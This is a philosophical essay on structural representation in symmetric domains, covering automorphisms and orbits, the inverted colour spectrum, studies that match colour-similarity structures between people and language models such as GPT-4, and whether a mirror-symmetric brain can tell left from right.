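# Structural representation in symmetric domains: when structure cannot tell a target from its mirror image

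## When does a domain match itself in more than one way?

Structural representation depends on a match between the relations among the things that do the representing and the relations among the things they represent. A street map is the standard example. If one dot on the map is nearer to a second dot than to a third, the junction it represents is also nearer to the second junction than to the third. Many philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists think that some inner states work in a similar way. On this view, a pattern of activity in a brain or an artificial network represents a thing partly because the pattern is related to other inner states as the thing is related to other things.

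A vehicle is the internal state or activation pattern that represents something. On a map, the vehicle is an ink mark. Its target is the thing, property or domain it is supposed to represent, and its content is what it represents the target as being.

Suppose a town's street plan is symmetric about a north–south avenue, and someone draws a map of it on tracing paper, with no names or compass arrow. The map fits the town equally well face up or face down. A dot that falls on a western junction when the map is face up falls on the matching eastern junction when it is face down, and the pattern of lines doesn't favour either match. Something similar can happen with left and right, some colour spaces, and addition on a clock. Philosophers disagree about whether this exposes a gap in structural theories or shows that there was never a fact about which match is correct.

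### Why matching seemed a good basis for content

A traveller can measure distances on a map and learn something about the ground without walking there. The philosopher Chris Swoyer called this surrogative reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* treats it as a condition on any good theory of scientific representation that reasoning about the representation yields claims about the thing represented, as an X-ray picture yields information about bones. This requires relations in the representation to match relations in the thing represented. If the dots on a map only listed junctions, without matching their layout, the traveller could learn nothing from the distances between them.

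Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, describes a further argument that defenders of structural representation draw from maps. Nobody doubts that maps represent, so if a brain uses an inner mechanism the way a traveller uses a map, there seems to be just as little doubt that the mechanism represents. A favourite candidate is the "place cells" in the rat hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another, and when the rat rests, they fire in sequences that correspond to routes, apparently to help it choose a short one.

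Artiga doubts that the notion can explain this much. If "using" a match is read loosely, even a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on at the ultrasound of a hunting bat would qualify, since some relation between "on" and "off" always corresponds to some relation between ultrasound and its absence. A stricter reading excludes the cricket by requiring the animal to use the relation between the vehicles as well as the vehicles themselves. But Artiga suspects that the explanation may then come from the added conditions rather than the notion itself.

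In Robert Cummins's especially bold version of the theory, as Millikan reports it in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, a representation equally represents everything whose structure it matches. What it is *about* on a given occasion depends on its function. For example, a chess program builds an internal structure that matches some board position. The structure's function at that point in the game is to match the current position, so the current position is the target, and the program is in error if the structure matches a different one. Nicholas Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) sets a stricter condition on the match, which helps to fix content only if the system relies on it.

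Swoyer, Cummins and Shea all need there to be a match. Whether there is only one depends on the domain.

### The symmetries of some small domains

A structure is a set of elements together with some chosen relations on them, and different choices can give the same elements different collections of symmetries. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter on symmetry in machine learning, illustrates this with the plane, which can be treated as a bare set of points, as a space with distances, or as a space with only a notion of continuity.

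An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of two domains in which each relation under consideration holds among elements of one domain exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the other. An automorphism, or symmetry, is an isomorphism from a domain to itself. Every domain has at least one automorphism, the identity, which leaves every element where it is. An automorphism is nontrivial if it moves at least one element.

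Three points in a line, A, B and C, with the relation "comes before", have only one automorphism, the identity. An automorphism has to send A to a point that nothing comes before, and A is the only such point. It has to send C to a point that doesn't come before any other, and only C qualifies. B must then go to B. A domain whose only automorphism is the identity is called rigid.

If we drop the order and keep only the relation "lies between", A and C can swap places, because B still lies between them. B must stay where it is, because it is the only point that lies between two others. So the unordered line has two automorphisms, the identity and the reflection that swaps A and C.

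The set of corners of an unlabelled square, with the relation "shares a side with", matches itself in eight ways. The first corner can go to any of the four positions. One of its neighbours must then go to one of the two positions next to that, which fixes where the remaining two corners go. The four times two, or eight, matches are four rotations, including the one that leaves every corner in place, and four reflections.

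An element's orbit is the set of elements that the domain's automorphisms can map it to. In the unordered line, the two ends form one orbit and the middle point forms another by itself. A domain can therefore have a symmetry and still contain elements that every symmetry leaves in place.

| Domain | Relation | Automorphisms | Orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bare points | none | 6 | all three together |
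| Three points, unordered line | lies between | 2 | the two ends; the middle |
| Three points, ordered line | comes before | 1 | each point alone |
| Four corners of a square | shares a side with | 8 | all four together |

### Counting the matchings

Each of these numbers is also the number of ways a set of vehicles can match the corresponding domain. To see why, suppose f is an isomorphism from the vehicles to the domain, and s is an automorphism of the domain. Applying f and then s gives a new assignment, which sends each vehicle v to s(f(v)).

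The new assignment is also an isomorphism. It is one-to-one because f and s both are. For the relations, let R be any relation on the domain and R\* its counterpart among the vehicles. R\* holds between vehicles v and w exactly when R holds between f(v) and f(w), because f is an isomorphism. R holds between f(v) and f(w) exactly when it holds between s(f(v)) and s(f(w)), because s is an automorphism. Put the two together and R\* holds between v and w exactly when R holds between their new partners. (Relations with one place, or with three or more, go the same way.)

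Different automorphisms also give different matchings. Since f leaves no element out, it pairs some vehicle with each element d. If s and t send d to different elements, that vehicle gets a different partner under s than under t.

There are no other perfect matchings. Let g be any perfect matching of the same vehicles to the same domain. Going back along f from each element of the domain to its vehicle, then forward along g, maps the domain to itself and preserves every relation, so this map is an automorphism. Applying f and then this automorphism gives g. Hence if there is one perfect matching, there are exactly as many as the domain has automorphisms.

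For the unordered line, let the vehicles be x, y and z, with y between the other two. One matching sends x to A, y to B and z to C. Following it with the reflection gives a second matching, which sends x to C, y to B and z to A. Both matchings are perfect, so structure determines that y represents the middle point but not which end x represents. This is a symmetry ambiguity, meaning that structure does not determine which member of an orbit a vehicle represents, and it cannot arise in a rigid domain.

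The proof depends on a fixed correspondence between relations among the vehicles and relations in the domain. If that correspondence can vary, there can be more matchings. The ordered line is rigid, but if "comes before" among the vehicles may stand for either "comes before" or "comes after" in the domain, a reversed assignment fits as well as the original. Millikan allows for this when she observes that two structures often match in several ways, so some initial correlations between objects, or between relations, are needed before any element has a definite counterpart. An anchor is an element whose vehicle is fixed by something other than structure, such as a label or a cause. A street name printed on the map of the mirror-image town provides one.

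Many writers, including Artiga, define structural correspondence by a looser kind of matching called a homomorphism, which allows two vehicles to stand for the same thing. This leaves at least as many matchings as before, because if a homomorphism covers the whole domain, following it with an automorphism gives another that is just as good.

### What a structural description can single out

If a purely structural description is true of one element, it is true of every element in that element's orbit. So no such description, however long, can pick out an element from the rest of its orbit.

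Caulton and Butterfield (2011), in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*, prove this for descriptions in first-order logic, which combine basic relations using words like "not", "and" and "there is". Suppose some description were true of an element a and false of s(a), where s is an automorphism. If the description begins with "not", the part after the "not" also separates a from s(a). If it is a conjunction, at least one half separates them. If it has the form "there is something such that…", then some inner clause holds of certain elements and fails of their images under s, or the other way round. Repeating these steps eventually yields a basic relation that holds among some elements but not among their images, or the other way round, which contradicts the assumption that s is an automorphism because automorphisms preserve basic relations.

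In the unordered line, "lies between two other points" is true of B alone, while "lies between no other points" is true of both A and C. Any more elaborate description is true of both A and C or of neither. The proof assumes that descriptions contain no names. If A's name were allowed, "is A" would distinguish A from C, so a label counts as an addition to the structure. The restriction has a long history. *Chasing Individuation* (2016) finds it in Rudolf Carnap and Hermann Weyl, who took structural or objective features to be those that every automorphism preserves.

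In finite domains the converse also holds, so if no structural description separates two elements, some automorphism carries one to the other. Two elements of a finite domain therefore share an orbit exactly when no description separates them. In an infinite domain, every automorphism can leave a collection of points unchanged even though the collection has no description. Barrett's *What Do Symmetries Tell Us About Structure?* gives an example in which infinitely many points each carry a distinguishing mark. The only automorphism is the identity, which leaves every collection unchanged, but there are more collections than possible descriptions.

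*A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) applies the orbit fact to AI systems with more than one descendant. If a symmetry of the representation swaps two copies, and the question asked of them respects that symmetry, any structural criterion for recognising a successor must treat the copies alike, so a reason for preferring one must come from outside that representation.

The members of an orbit are still distinct. The purely structural statement "There are exactly two points that lie between no others" is true of the unordered line. Each end bears the relation "is at the opposite end from" to the other, and neither bears it to itself. Caulton and Butterfield call such pairs weakly discernible. They illustrate this with Max Black's case of two exactly similar spheres a mile apart. Black offered the spheres as two things with no qualitative difference, but each is a mile from the other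 and (if space does not curve back on itself) neither is a mile from itself. This relation is enough to establish that there are two spheres, but not to pick out either one.

Some philosophers find this circular, because the claim that a sphere is not a mile from itself seems to presuppose that the sphere a mile away is a different one. This objection has some force against using the relation to explain the difference, but not against the more modest claim that one can truly state the difference in structural terms.

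A domain can match itself in more than one way even when all its relations are one-way. For example, suppose three points are evenly spaced on a circle, with an arrow from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first. Every pair has a direction, but rotating the circle by a third of a turn moves each point to the next and preserves all the arrows. "The one the arrow points to" therefore identifies a point only for someone who has already identified the point the arrow comes from.

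### Matching the wrong domain altogether

A more familiar complaint against structural theories is that matches are too easy to find. The ordered line matches three floors of a house, three sisters in order of age and any three moments in an afternoon. If any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, the line matches any three objects, because we can pair them with A, B and C and define a relation among them by copying "comes before" across. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, calls this the uniqueness problem, since a representation will always match more than one outside system. Millikan raises a version of it against Cummins's chess program, whose internal structure could, on a suitable reading, match any position.

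Shea's requirement of use is a reasonable reply to this complaint, but it doesn't remove symmetry ambiguity. It excludes relations invented by copying, because a brain couldn't respond to them and they wouldn't help an animal find food. But suppose a system's processing does respond to the relation among its vehicles, and the relation in the world does matter to its task. Composing the matching with an automorphism of the domain gives a second matching, with the same relation among the vehicles, the same domain and the same relation in the world. If the first matching passed the test on those grounds, so does the second. In the rat, a place cell is tied to one spot rather than another mainly because it fires there, which is a correlation with the outside world and so an anchor.

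Symmetry ambiguity is also different from the freedom to reorder a neural network's hidden units. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* describes how permuting these units along with their connections leaves what the network computes unchanged. That freedom concerns the arrangement of the network and exists even when the represented domain is rigid.

### Fewer symmetries, more structure

The three points in the table above have six automorphisms with no relation, two with betweenness, and one with order. (The order determines which point lies between the others, so the points with order also have betweenness.) An automorphism has to preserve every relation, so adding a relation can rule out automorphisms but never create new ones. Marking one corner of the square, for example, reduces its eight automorphisms to two, the identity and the reflection in the diagonal through that corner.

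Philosophers of physics use symmetries to measure how much structure a theory attributes to the world. Barrett and Manchak give the standard example in *What Do Privileged Coordinates Tell Us About Structure?* Newtonian spacetime has a standard of absolute rest that Galilean spacetime lacks. Adding a constant velocity to everything is therefore a symmetry only of Galilean spacetime, so Newtonian spacetime has more structure. *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument* (2019) applies this to representation. Someone who uses a vector space to represent directions in space has much freedom in choosing which vector stands for which direction. Extra structure on the vectors reduces that freedom, as does each choice already made.

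Researchers disagree about how to turn this into an exact measure. The usual criterion is that X has at least as much structure as Y if every automorphism of X is also an automorphism of Y. This makes sense only when X and Y have the same elements. In *Comparing the Structures of Mathematical Objects*, Wilhelm (2021) argues for comparing the automorphism groups instead, meaning how the symmetries combine, whatever elements they act on. In *On automorphism criteria for comparing amounts of mathematical structure*, Barrett, Manchak and Weatherall (2023) reply that this gives absurd results. Two points with no relations would have at least as much structure as addition on a five-hour clock, because swapping the two points behaves like one of the clock's symmetries. They prefer to compare structures relative to a particular way of placing the elements of one among the elements of the other.

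Barrett and colleagues find even this repair inadequate, because every criterion based only on automorphisms fails for rigid domains. If the middle point of the ordered line is painted red, it gains a feature that the order did not give it, but the line still has only one automorphism. They conclude that automorphisms do not capture all of a domain's structure. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to rank physical theories by their symmetries. Counting matchings does not require such a ranking, and the ordered line matches its vehicles in exactly one way with or without the paint.

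## Could two colours be swapped without changing the structure of colour?

In 1689 John Locke imagined that a violet gives one man the colour experience that a marigold gives another, and vice versa. Both men call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", and they can tell the flowers apart equally well. Locke concluded that nobody could ever discover that their experiences differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* credits him with the first explicit description of what philosophers now call the inverted spectrum.

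Locke's conclusion depends on whether colour has a symmetry. The two men have the same range of colour experiences, but different surfaces produce them in each man. If this rearrangement is an automorphism of colour space, two flowers that look very similar to one man look just as similar to the other. If it isn't, an experimenter could tell the men apart by asking about the right relation between colours.

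Locke also thought that neither man's ideas would be false, because each idea goes regularly with the same kind of flower. The flowers anchor each idea to a colour, but they leave open how the experience feels, or its quale (plural qualia). A theory of content that ignored the flowers and used only the relations among inner states would also leave open which colour each state represents.

### The shape of colour space

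Colour scientists summarise people's judgments of similarity by placing similar colours close together in a space. In the simplest version, the hues form a circle that runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Four of the hues, called the unique hues, are pure shades of red, yellow, green and blue. The unique green, for example, looks neither bluish nor yellowish. Every other hue looks like a mixture of two unique hues, as orange looks both reddish and yellowish. Red is opposite green and blue is opposite yellow, and no colour looks both reddish and greenish, or both bluish and yellowish.

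Colours also differ in lightness and in saturation, which is how vivid a hue is. Together with hue, these two dimensions form a three-dimensional solid. Lightness runs up a central axis from black through the greys to white. The angle around the axis gives the hue, and the distance from it gives the saturation, so pastels are nearer the axis than vivid colours. The solid is lopsided, because the most saturated yellow is much lighter than the most saturated blue.

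### Which swaps could escape notice?

If similarity between hues is the only relation that counts, any rotation of the hue circle is a symmetry, and so is any reflection across a line through its centre. The psychologist Stephen Palmer's *Consciousness and Isomorphism* begins with the most literal inversion, a reflection that turns the rainbow upside down. Someone with reversed experiences would see red, orange and green paint the way other people see purple, blue and yellowish green. She would still say that red is more like orange than like green, because purple is more like blue than like yellowish green.

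The unique hues give her away. When she looks at purple paint, she has the experience that others have of pure red. She would therefore say that purple looks pure and that red looks like a mixture, and nobody with normal colour vision says that. (Locke's own example exchanges only blue and yellow, so the failure of rainbow reversal doesn't settle his case.)

Only eight automorphisms remain if they must send unique hues to unique hues. These are the symmetries of a square with red, yellow, green and blue at its corners, ignoring which colour is at which corner.

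Lightness removes most of these. If yellow and blue traded places, the inverted person would say that vivid blue things are lighter than vivid yellow ones. She could avoid this only if black and white had traded places too. Palmer is left with three transformations that might escape detection, besides the identity:

- red–green reversal, which leaves everything else alone;
- blue–yellow reversal, which also exchanges black and white;
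- complete reversal, which exchanges all three pairs.

Blue–yellow reversal and complete reversal both preserve how much two colours differ in lightness, but they turn "lighter than" into "darker than". They are automorphisms if the structure contains only the size of differences in lightness, just as the unordered line contains only betweenness. If the structure also includes "lighter than", only red–green reversal is still an automorphism.

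Palmer then considers colour categories. English has eleven basic colour terms, which are common single words used mainly for colours. Six of them name black, white and the four unique hues. The others include mixtures, such as orange (red and yellow), purple (red and blue), pink (white and red) and brown (black and yellow). No language in the surveys Palmer draws on has a basic term for blue-green, yellow-green, light green, dark red or dark green. If this pattern reflects colour experience rather than an accident of vocabulary, a true symmetry should send every category to another category. The table shows the results for the four mixtures.

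| | Red–green reversal | Blue–yellow reversal (with black–white) | Complete reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | yellow-green: no term | purple | blue-green: no term |
| Purple | blue-green: no term | orange | yellow-green: no term |
| Pink | light green: no term | dark red: no term | dark green: no term |
| Brown | brown | light blue: a term in Russian, not in English | light blue: a term in Russian, not in English |

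Pink alone rules out all three transformations. Blue–yellow reversal comes closest to working in Russian, where *goluboi* names the light blue that would correspond to brown.

Palmer isn't sure that anyone would notice these failures. A red–green reversed person should find it odd that there is a word for orange and none for yellow-green, but after a lifetime of using the usual words, it might not seem odd. So he concludes that the behavioural evidence rules out either every swap or every swap but three, depending on how strongly the colour categories count as evidence.

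Palmer even thinks that red–green reversed people may exist. The visual system codes red and green by taking the difference between the signals from two of the eye's three kinds of cone cell, the long-wavelength and medium-wavelength cones. One genetic variant puts the medium-wavelength pigment in both kinds, and another puts the long-wavelength pigment in both. Either variant alone makes a person red–green colour-blind. Someone with both variants would have the two pigments swapped, so their red–green signal would work but have its sign reversed. Nobody has identified such a person, perhaps because the reversal is so hard to detect, as Palmer suggests, or perhaps because no such people exist.

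### How lopsided is colour?

The case against inversion rests on more than vocabulary. Jeff Speaks (2007) lists several asymmetries in *Intentionalist reply 1*, including one he puts as a question: "Why is there no such thing as blackish yellow?" A darkened blue still looks blue, but a darkened yellow looks brown, which most people don't see as a kind of yellow. This counts against exchanging blue and yellow, even if black and white are exchanged too, because dark yellow would then correspond to light blue, which still looks blue.

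Red–green reversal leaves yellow and black where they are, so the absence of a blackish yellow doesn't count against it. The number of distinguishable hues is a better objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two common ways to draw the hue circle. The Natural Colour System spaces hues by how much of each unique hue they seem to contain, which puts the four unique hues at equal distances and makes the circle look perfectly symmetric. The Munsell system has five equally spaced hues (red, yellow, green, blue and purple), because people can distinguish more steps between blue and red than between yellow and green. Blue is two steps from red on the Munsell circle but only one from green, so exchanging red and green changes their distances from blue.

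The same unevenness affects Locke's blue–yellow swap if it is a half-turn of the circle. A half-turn sends the bluish reds to the yellowish greens. There are more bluish reds than yellowish greens, so the half-turn isn't even one-to-one, and some bluish reds that most people can tell apart would look identical to the inverted person. An ordinary test of colour discrimination would reveal this.

Some of the other asymmetries are less secure. For example, red seems warm and blue seems cool, but people may have learned that from fire and water. Even so, there are enough asymmetries that human colour space probably has no exact automorphism apart from the identity, although red–green reversal comes closest to being one.

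### Does it matter that human colour is lopsided?

Many philosophers think that it doesn't, because they use the inverted spectrum to test general theories of the mind. According to functionalism, for example, a mental state is of a certain kind because of its causal role: what produces it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. If any possible creature could have two experiences that differ in quality but play exactly the same role, functionalism about those qualities is false, whether or not a human could have them.

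Ned Block replies to the colour scientists that something in the human genome may make people willing to name light red but not light green. There could still be people with visual experience much like ours who find the two equally natural to name. The asymmetries would then be facts about our species, and a general theory of what experience is could not rely on them.

Sydney Shoemaker considers a more familiar symmetric case: seeing in black, white and grey, which people know from photographs and old films. These shades form a line from white to black. Swapping white with black, and each light grey with the corresponding dark grey, preserves the degree of similarity between any two shades.

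Speaks cites Justin Broackes's *Black and White and the Inverted Spectrum* (2007) as a reply to the black-and-white case. The example does look weaker on inspection. Reflecting the grey line reverses "lighter than", so the inversion goes unnoticed only if the inverted viewer consistently applies the word "lighter" to the relation that everyone else experiences as darker, including with lamps, shadows and unlit rooms. She would experience white all around her in a dark cellar and black when a light flashed. If glare is unpleasant partly because of how white looks, and not only because of what strong light does to the eye, her reactions would reveal the inversion. Shoemaker could say that this link is contingent too, but then he would be describing an imagined creature, and the example was appealing because it used an experience people already have.

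David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that every possible quality space must be asymmetrical. This would defeat both Block and Shoemaker, but it is a very strong claim. The two ends of the unordered line are distinct even though a symmetry exchanges them, so the idea of a structure does not rule out symmetric elements. Any argument for the claim must therefore rest on what it is to be a quality of experience.

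### A creature with three interchangeable channels

An imaginary creature with a perfectly symmetric colour space shows what an undetectable inversion would involve. Suppose it experiences each point in a scene as three amounts, one each of red, green and blue, and that the three channels are alike in every respect, so none is lighter, warmer or more finely graded than another.

Like three bare points, the three channels have six permutations. One leaves every channel in place. Three swap a pair, either red with green, green with blue, or blue with red. The other two are rotations. One sends red to green, green to blue and blue to red, and the other does the reverse. All six are automorphisms of the creature's colour space.

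If the creature had a physically identical twin whose experiences of red and blue were swapped, blood would give the twin the experience that the sky gives the original. The twin would still call blood "red", since that is the word for its colour. David Chalmers describes such a twin in *The Conscious Mind*.

Someone tells the original and the twin to imagine turning red into green, green into blue, and blue into red. The original does this. The twin follows the same instructions, but uses "red" for the blue quality and "blue" for the red one. So the twin turns the blue quality into green, green into red, and red into blue, which is the opposite rotation.

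This happens because swaps and rotations do not commute, meaning that their order matters. If s is the red–blue swap and r is the rotation that the original performs, the twin's operation amounts to s, then r, then s again. Starting from the red quality, s gives blue, r turns blue into red, and s turns red back into blue, whereas r alone would have turned red into green. Only two of the six permutations, leaving everything alone and swapping red with blue, come out the same for the original and the twin. If the instruction is to swap red and green, for example, the twin swaps blue and green.

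Neither of them would notice anything wrong. After the rotation, both correctly say that blood looks the way grass used to look.

Mathematicians call an operation equivariant if permuting its input permutes its output in the same way. Turning half of the visual field grey is equivariant because it treats the three channels alike, but rotating the channels in a fixed direction is not. An output is invariant if permuting the input leaves it unchanged. The creatures' outward behaviour has to be invariant, or the twins would behave differently. A creature that said "red" whenever its red quality was strongest would violate this requirement, because its twin would call the sky red. It could instead say "red" when something matches its memory of blood, because the swap changes the memory along with the sight.

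Equivariance also limits what a creature can get from a single colour. It cannot get a direction for the rotation from a patch of pure red, because exchanging green and blue leaves the patch unchanged but reverses the direction. It can get one from a patch with unequal amounts of red, green and blue, for example by going from the largest amount to the middle one to the smallest. If both twins use that rule on the same patch, they again rotate in opposite directions.

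If an inverted twin's colours change, everything the twin does with colours has to change too, so the rest of their mental life cannot stay the same. This makes the inversion more complicated but not contradictory, although some philosophers doubt that a difference is real if no comparison could ever reveal it.

### Matching colours without labels

Kawakita, Tsuchiya, Oizumi and their colleagues have developed a way to test how many good matches human colour similarity allows. The usual method correlates two people's similarity judgments colour by colour, assuming that one person's red corresponds to the other's red. The new method removes the labels and uses a computer to find the best match from the similarities alone. The researchers use the labels again only at the end, to check whether red was matched with red.

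In *Is my “red” your “red”?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked people online to rate how different pairs of colours looked. The participants were 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision, most of whom probably had some form of red–green deficiency. The 93 colours used gave 4,371 possible pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. No participant judged more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the judgments of groups of 128 people. From each group's ratings they estimated a position for every colour in a 20-dimensional space, then calculated a table of the distances between colours.

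The matching method is called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Let D(i,j) be the distance between colours i and j in one group, and D′(k,l) the distance between colours k and l in the other. A matching plan Γ gives a weight Γ(i,k) to the pairing of i with k. The computer looks for the plan that minimises the sum, over all i, j, k and l, of

(D(i,j) − D′(k,l))² × Γ(i,k) × Γ(j,l).

The sum is small when any two colours in one group are about as far apart as the colours they are matched with in the other. The search can get stuck on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, so the researchers ran it 200 times for each pair of groups and kept the plan with the smallest misfit.

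They repeated the comparison with 20 random pairs of groups. The table shows the average share of colours whose correct partner ranked first, or in the top five, in the best plan.

| Groups compared | Correct partner first | Correct partner in first five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

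An ordinary correlation barely shows the failure to match the typical and atypical groups. In one example pair, the two distance tables had a correlation of 0.66. The researchers think the match fails because reds and greens are close together for the atypical group and far apart for the typical one.

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used the same 93 colours to compare people with OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model the colours as six-character hexadecimal codes and asked it to rate the similarity of every pair. They averaged five rounds of each model's ratings and pooled ratings from people with the same type of colour vision. Matching GPT-4 with people who have typical colour vision paired 91.4% of the colours correctly, compared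 with 11.8% for GPT-3.5.

They also tried two standard formulas for the difference between colours, to check whether the models were just applying one. Distances in RGB, which describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, gave 5.4%. LAB, whose formula is meant to reflect perceived difference, gave 4.3%, although its correlation with human judgments (0.71) was nearly as high as GPT-4's (0.77). So GPT-4 had evidently learned more about human colour similarity than these formulas capture. It may have helped that the human participants lived in an English-speaking region, because GPT-4's training data may have been mostly English.

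### What a good match says about symmetry

If exchanging reds and greens left every distance in one group's table unchanged, any matching plan would have a reversed version with exactly the same misfit, because the reversal only reorders the terms of the sum. The computer would then return the reversed plan instead of the correct one about half the time. A reversed plan matches vivid reds to greens, far from their correct partners. The correct partner was in the first five 94% of the time on average, so few of the 20 comparisons could have returned reversed plans. In the typical groups, about half the colours missed their exact partner, but most of those landed close to it, which looks like noise rather than an inversion.

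This is good evidence that the pooled similarity structure of these 93 colours has none of Palmer's three reversals as an exact symmetry, but it doesn't show that colour space itself is rigid. Three unevenly spaced points on a circle can be matched to themselves in only one way, even though the circle has infinitely many symmetries. Both groups judged the same 93 colours, so an uneven choice of colours could likewise have helped the computer match them. A more direct test would use colours in mirror-image pairs and compare the misfit of the best plan with that of the best reversed plan.

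A low score is harder to interpret, because a symmetric structure can score low even when it fits perfectly. For example, permuting the three channels of RGB changes no distances, so symmetry could explain some of the failure there. Kawakita and colleagues have better evidence that typical and atypical colour vision differ in structure, because the misfit that remained after the best match was consistently larger between the two populations than within either.

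Pooling also hides differences between individuals. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers built a separate colour space for each participant from judgments of 58 colours, and found that these spaces were better at predicting the same person's judgments of new comparisons. Matching two individuals reliably would take far more data than the 93-colour experiment collected; Kawakita and colleagues estimate at least 4,000 judgments from each person. The overall pattern, however, seems to appear early in life. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study in which Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues found nearly the same structure in children as in adults.

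### What it leaves open about experience

If human colour similarity is rigid, a fixed set of colour experiences cannot be reassigned among surfaces without changing some of the similarities. This rules out a neighbour with inverted colour experiences only if the neighbour has the same set of experiences. Palmer points out that another person's experiences might be of a completely different kind and still be related to one another in the same way. There might also be no experiences at all, only processing that sorts wavelengths as a colour-sighted person does. In either case, symmetry would be irrelevant, because the alternative mapping would be between two different domains.

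Palmer's general conclusion, which he calls the isomorphism constraint, is that behaviour can determine a person's experiences only up to isomorphism. People can establish that they all find red more like orange than like green, but they cannot establish in the same way that they share the experience of red.

Kawakita and colleagues accept this limit. They treat a structural match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They give GPT-4 as an example, and don't conclude from its excellent match that it sees colours. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen uses language models in the same way to argue against press reports that the research had shown that people share their colour experiences.

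GPT-4's result also raises a difficulty for the argument from asymmetry. The model reproduced the human pattern from colour codes, so what people write about colour must contain much of that pattern. A red–green reversed person might therefore have learned some of the usual judgments from other people, as Palmer suspected about colour words. She is unlikely to have learned all of them this way, because the participants were rating patches in front of them, and few people have read anything about how one greyish pink compares with another.

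Biology might reveal more about colour experience than behaviour can. Palmer imagines a drug, "invertacillin", that exchanges the pigments in two kinds of cone. Someone who took it would notice that blood now looked green, because people can compare their own experiences before and after. If researchers then found people whose cones naturally had their pigments exchanged in this way, they could infer that those people's colours were reversed relative to everyone else's. The inference assumes that differences in experience come from biological differences, and that the researchers have found all the relevant ones. Palmer thinks researchers have almost no chance of ever completing such a project.

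Brain recordings have the same limit. In a study covered in Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people as they looked at reds, greens and yellows. They then used those recordings to predict, from brain activity alone, which colour a person was seeing. The predictions worked because different brains respond to colours in similar ways. If biology determines experience, this similarity is some evidence against widespread inversion, although Bartels says the findings cannot show how it feels to see red.

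## Can a symmetric brain or network tell left from right?

Human colour space is probably too asymmetric for a swap of colours to go unnoticed, but the human body is almost exactly symmetric. A left-right reflection maps each eye, limb and half of the brain almost perfectly onto its counterpart. In *On Telling Left From Right* (Scientific American, 1971), the psychologists Michael Corballis and Ivan Beale argued that children and animals have trouble telling left from right because of this symmetry in the nervous system.

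The physicist Ernst Mach connected the body's symmetry with how directions feel. In *Space and Geometry*, he wrote that "up" and "down" come with entirely different feelings, as do "near" and "far", but that the feelings of "right" and "left" are more alike. Corballis and Beale later went further and concluded that a perfectly symmetric organism could not give different names to a pattern and its mirror image.

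### The looking-glass argument

Corballis (2018), in *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*, imagines a perfectly symmetric person who says "dee" to a d and "bee" to a b. Reflecting the whole scene in a mirror leaves the person unchanged, down to the nerve cells, but turns each letter into the other, so the reflected person says "dee" to a b and "bee" to a d. The same person cannot consistently respond in both ways, so a perfectly symmetric person could not reliably name the letters.

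The argument also fits on one line. Let f(x) be what a system does when x is in front of it, and let M be the reflection. If the system is symmetric, reflecting what it sees reflects what it does, so f(Mx) = M f(x). A spoken word sounds the same in a mirror, so if f(x) is a word, M f(x) = f(x). Therefore

f(Mx) = M f(x) = f(x),

and the letter gets the same name as its mirror image. The system as a whole is equivariant, like the inverted twins in the colour example, and its speech has to be invariant.

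A symmetric system here must have symmetric memories as well as symmetric anatomy, so a brain with two identically shaped halves would not qualify if it had learned something lopsided. The argument also assumes that a reflected nerve cell would work just like the original. Making the system random doesn't help much, because the same proof then applies to the probabilities of its responses. The system might sometimes say "dee" to a d, but it would be just as likely to say "dee" to a b.

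Mirror reflection also leaves some nonverbal responses unchanged. In Corballis's example, a pigeon pecks at a key showing a line sloping at 45 degrees and ignores a key showing the mirror-image line. A symmetric pigeon couldn't do this consistently, so a pigeon that learns to do it must be asymmetric in some way. Failure doesn't show that a pigeon is symmetric, because even a very asymmetric one might not have learned the task.

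### Turning towards a light without naming its side

A network with two light sensors shows what a symmetric system can still do. Let L be the brightness at the left sensor and R the brightness at the right. Reflection swaps L and R.

| Position of the light | L | R | L + R | L − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight ahead | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A unit that computes L + R measures total brightness, which is the same whichever side the light is on. A unit that computes L − R changes sign when the light changes sides. If the system turns left by L − R, with negative values meaning a turn to the right, it will turn towards the light on either side. The wiring can be symmetric, with L − R driving the muscle for left turns when it is positive and R − L driving the muscle for right turns when it is positive.

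Suppose an engineer connects L − R to a loudspeaker that says "left". To keep the system symmetric, she must also connect R − L to the mirror image of that word. But the mirror image of the spoken word "left" is the same word, so the system says "left" whichever side the light is on. To make it say "right" when the light is on the right, she must wire the two sides differently. A symmetric system can still turn left or right depending on where the light is, because the two turns are mirror images of each other.

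Corballis points out that a symmetric animal could follow a winding trail, and that a symmetric child could easily point to the round side of a b or a d but could not give the two letters different names. The letters produce different states in the child's brain, but each state is the mirror image of the other, and a symmetric brain has no way to attach a different word to each.

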